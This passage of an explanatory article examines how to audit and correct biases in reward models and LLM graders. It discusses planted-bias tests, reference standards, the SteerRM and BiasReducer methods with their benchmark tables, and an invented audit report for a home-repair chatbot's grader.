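The language model kept proposing the "Sure" opening even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. Wang and colleagues infer that it also proposes features that don't separate high scores from low ones. It may simply name whatever stands out in the answers. Running the test with no planted bias would show how often it names these features anyway.

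Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That is plausible for familiar features, but the test provides little evidence about strange ones such as triple spaces. The test also covers only the first step, and later steps can still drop a good candidate.

An analyst who uses regression can plant a bias in the verdicts instead. For example, the analyst can pick a random 20% of the pairs in which only one answer has headings, and set their verdicts to favour that answer. If headings had no effect before, answers with headings now win 60% of these pairs, a win-rate difference of 20 points. The analyst then repeats the audit on many altered copies, retraining the autoencoder each time because its features also vary by chance. If all 30 of 30 runs find the bias, the true detection rate is probably above 90%. The analyst can then test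 weaker effects and rarer features to find where the audit starts to fail.

### One preference, three standards

Whether a preference counts as an error can depend heavily on the reference standard, as the legal advice case shows. On Reddit questions, gpt-5.1 favoured comments about facts and formal processes over comments that suggest lawsuits or surveillance equipment, more strongly than Reddit users did. Wedgwood and colleagues compared the model only with Reddit votes, and they left the question of which preferences suit a grader for a particular task to future work.

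Suppose a grader compares 200 pairs of comments. In each pair, one comment urges the user to sue or install cameras, and the other tells the user to check the facts first. The grader picks the careful comment in 140 pairs, or 70%.

| Standard | Invented result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices | Forum users pick the careful comment in 124 pairs (62%) | Too cautious by 8 percentage points |
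| Correct answers | In 80 pairs, lawyers find a false statement of law in exactly one comment; the grader picks that comment 15% of the time, whichever kind it is | No bias found |
| Written rubric | A comment must warn of costs and legal risks before recommending a lawsuit or cameras; by this rule the careful comment should win 170 pairs (85%) | Not cautious enough by 15 points |

The lawyers can settle some questions, such as whether it is legal to record a neighbour's conversations, but their standard doesn't apply to the other 120 pairs. A rubric covers those, but its content depends on who writes it. A company worried about being sued might write a rubric that requires more caution than is good for users.

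The right standard depends on what the grader is for. If it predicts which comments a forum will like, the forum's votes are the right standard. If it trains a chatbot that gives legal advice, votes are a poor standard, because the voters lose nothing if a lawsuit fails and many know no more law than the user. It would be better to have lawyers check the grader and then help write a rubric. The developer should choose the standard before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick whichever one makes the grader look good.

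### When one language model judges another

Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of human judgement, which makes their definition of bias partly circular. The test shows that the reward model rewards a feature and Claude penalises it, but not which of them is wrong. They point out that the same set-up can compare any two models, even if neither is better. With the roles reversed, it would produce a list of Claude's biases.

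The search misses any bias that both models share, and it reports a false one if Claude is biased against something useful. Wang and colleagues checked the candidate biases by hand and printed examples, which helps catch false reports but not missed biases.

They expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and aligned enough, but they ran the search with only one judge. They are surely right about triple spaces, but another judge could easily disagree about advice to see a mental health professional.

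People could check the 17 final candidates with a modest amount of work. If three people each judged 50 rewrite pairs per candidate, they would make 2,550 choices in total. If the version with the feature won 15 of its 50 pairs, its true win rate would probably be between 19% and 44%, which is enough to confirm that people dislike the feature. To find faults that both models share, people would also have to judge some of the features that the search dropped because Claude liked them.

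### Testing whether a correction helps

A preference was probably causing errors if removing it makes the grader more accurate on questions with known answers. The gain can be small. BiasScope's retraining reduced the error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with no training.

The test also needs the right mix of pairs. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has three kinds. In Easy pairs the correct answer has the better formatting, in Hard pairs the wrong answer does, and in Normal pairs the formatting is the same. Removing a preference for formatting should raise accuracy on Hard pairs, lower it on Easy pairs and leave it unchanged on Normal pairs. But a grader that always picks the plainer answer scores 100% on Hard pairs, so a gain there could mean the preference has reversed instead of disappearing.

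*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three results for a method that suppresses formatting features inside a reward model. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, each paired with a copy that had the same words but no formatting. The researchers used a public autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B to find features that were more active in the Markdown versions, and chose ten whose difference in activity was large and varied little from pair to pair. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these ten features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

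They also tried a cruder method, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations without using an autoencoder.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six, original | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Average of six, SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Skywork, original | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Skywork, SteerRM | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
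| Skywork, direct subtraction | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| Tulu, original | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu, SteerRM | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Tulu, SteerRM with features chosen on Skywork | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

SteerRM raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 7.3 points on average but lowered it on Easy pairs by 5.1, and accuracy over all pairs rose by less than half a point. This trade can still be worthwhile for a training signal, because adding headings is easier for a model to learn than being right. But the average gap between Easy and Hard pairs fell only from 41.9 points to 29.5, which means much of the preference for formatting remained. Accuracy on Normal pairs fell slightly for all six models, which suggests they became slightly worse at judging content.

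Direct subtraction reversed Skywork's preference and made it stronger. The original model was 41.6 points more accurate on Easy pairs than on Hard ones, while the altered model was 60.7 points less accurate on Easy pairs than on Hard ones. Accuracy on the Hard pairs rose by 34 points, so someone who looked only at those pairs would think the correction had worked very well.

SteerRM requires no retraining, but it needs the reward model's weights, a suitable autoencoder and enough example pairs. With 100 pairs instead of 500, the gain on Skywork's Hard pairs fell from 9.2 points to 1.4, and with 50, overall accuracy dropped by 3.9 points. Choosing the features on a different reward model is also risky. Sun and colleagues stress that features chosen on Skywork improved the Hard results of all five other models, but overall accuracy fell for four of them, from 66.5% to 60.0% in Tulu's case.

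### Choosing how much to remove

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the reward model's activations alone and change only the weights w that turn its last list of numbers, h, into a score. Their method covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It learns how strongly each feature is present in an answer, using natural differences between answers and, for most features, rewrites. It then finds the direction C in which h varies with the feature, and edits the weights:

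w_new = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C.

The number λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose w = (1, 0.5), C = (0.6, 0.8), and h is (2, 1) for a short answer and (2.6, 1.8) for a longer version.

| λ | Score, short | Score, long | Lead of the long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

This gives the same scores as the repair by Fein and colleagues when λ = 1 and both use the same direction. The preference reverses when λ is above 1.

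For each feature, BiasReducer tries strengths up to 2 and keeps the one that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 points. Given a new set of answers, it ranks the features by how strongly they affect the scores and applies up to four edits. This doesn't require information about which answers are better.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models and compared BiasReducer with retraining on augmented preference data.

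| Test | Original | Retrained | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Chatbot Arena pairs | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The gains are large, but some may come from reversed preferences. In every Arena pair, people had chosen the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A grader that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. On these pairs, BiasReducer applied the length edit to the smallest reward model at λ = 1.5. When every strength was fixed at 1, that model's single-edit gain fell from 16.4 points to 4.0. The 2-point limit should prevent the worst damage, but results on Easy and Normal pairs would be a better safeguard.

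On JudgeBiasBench, BiasReducer also chose its edits separately for seven subsets, each built around one kind of bias. Answers in ordinary use aren't sorted by bias. Even with this advantage, BiasReducer did worse than retraining on the benchmark for two of the five reward models.

Training a chatbot on the corrected scores gives another kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with one of the reward models. Its answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original scores, but only to 285 with the corrected ones. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 74% of the answers needlessly wordy with the original scores and 58% with the corrected ones, and rated their quality at 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10 respectively. Unlike the word counts, these figures depend on a language model's judgement, and there were only 100 test prompts.

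An outside analyst can't use BiasReducer on a commercial grader, because BiasReducer needs the grader's weights. It also can't remove a newly discovered preference, such as the one for triple spaces, until someone adds that feature to the seven features it covers.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Two edits can interfere with each other. Suppose a reward model has w = (1, 1), the length direction is (1, 0), and the confidence direction is (0.6, 0.8). Removing length gives w = (0, 1). Removing confidence from the result gives w = (−0.48, 0.36), so the reward model now penalises length, because the two directions are not orthogonal. Removing both at once would avoid this interference.

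Something similar may explain one of BiasReducer's failures. The reward model InternLM2-7B gained 16.3 points on the Arena pairs with a single edit. Allowing a second edit cut the gain to 7.1, but allowing four raised it to 18.9. In another case, a sycophancy edit slightly lowered RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on all three tests.

These results show that an edit can do harm, but not that any edit strengthened a different bias, because Liu and colleagues don't report how each edit changed the reward model's other preferences. The OffsetBias model is a more direct example. Its developers retrained an existing model to remove other biases, and the retrained model favoured lists more strongly than the original. To catch such cases, a developer has to remeasure every known preference after each correction, including one like HUB-J's that adjusts only the verdicts.

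### A completed audit report

The report below is for an invented grader that compares answers for a company's home-repair chatbot. The company trains the chatbot on the winning answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 12,000 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, each graded once in random order; 600 further pairs with one correct answer |
| Order effect | The second answer wins 55% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, 14% of verdicts changed after a swap and 3% on plain repetition |
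| Share of cycles | 2.4% of 500 triples, but only 1 of the 318 triples in which every verdict survived a swap |
| Features found | 17 of 32 have usable descriptions; four went on to a rewrite test |
| Planted-bias test | The audit found a 20-point preference in 28 of 30 runs when the feature was active in an eighth of pairs, and in 3 of 30 when it was active in 1% |

The next table gives effects as win-rate differences in percentage points, with 90% intervals for the grader. The rewrite results show how often the version with the feature won, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

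| Feature | Grader | People | Rewrite | Reference standard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | +18 (14 to 22) | +15 | 59% | Human choices | Keep |
| Bold text | +12 (8 to 16) | +10 | 51% | None needed | No action, because rewriting didn't confirm an effect |
| Advice to hire a professional | +16 (12 to 20) | −4 | 58% | Rubric: only for gas, mains wiring and load-bearing walls | Error on all other jobs |
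| Confident tone | +10 (6 to 14) | +9 | 56% | Correct answers | Error |

People like a confident tone about as much as the grader does, so the preference would not count as a bias if human choices were the standard. The company uses correct answers as the standard instead, because its customers act on the advice. When the analyst added hedging to the correct answers in the 600 labelled pairs, the grader's error rate rose from 12% to 21%.

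The company adds two instructions to the grading prompt, one about when to recommend a professional and one to ignore how confident an answer sounds. It runs the labelled pairs again, in three groups of 200. Accuracy rises from 79% to 86% when the wrong answer sounds more confident, falls from 94% to 92% when the correct answer does, and stays at 91% when both sound equally confident. In new rewrite tests, answers that recommend a professional on jobs outside the rubric's list win only 51% of the time. But the version with bold text now wins 61% of the time, up from 51%, so the company tests bold text on labelled pairs before it adopts the new prompt.
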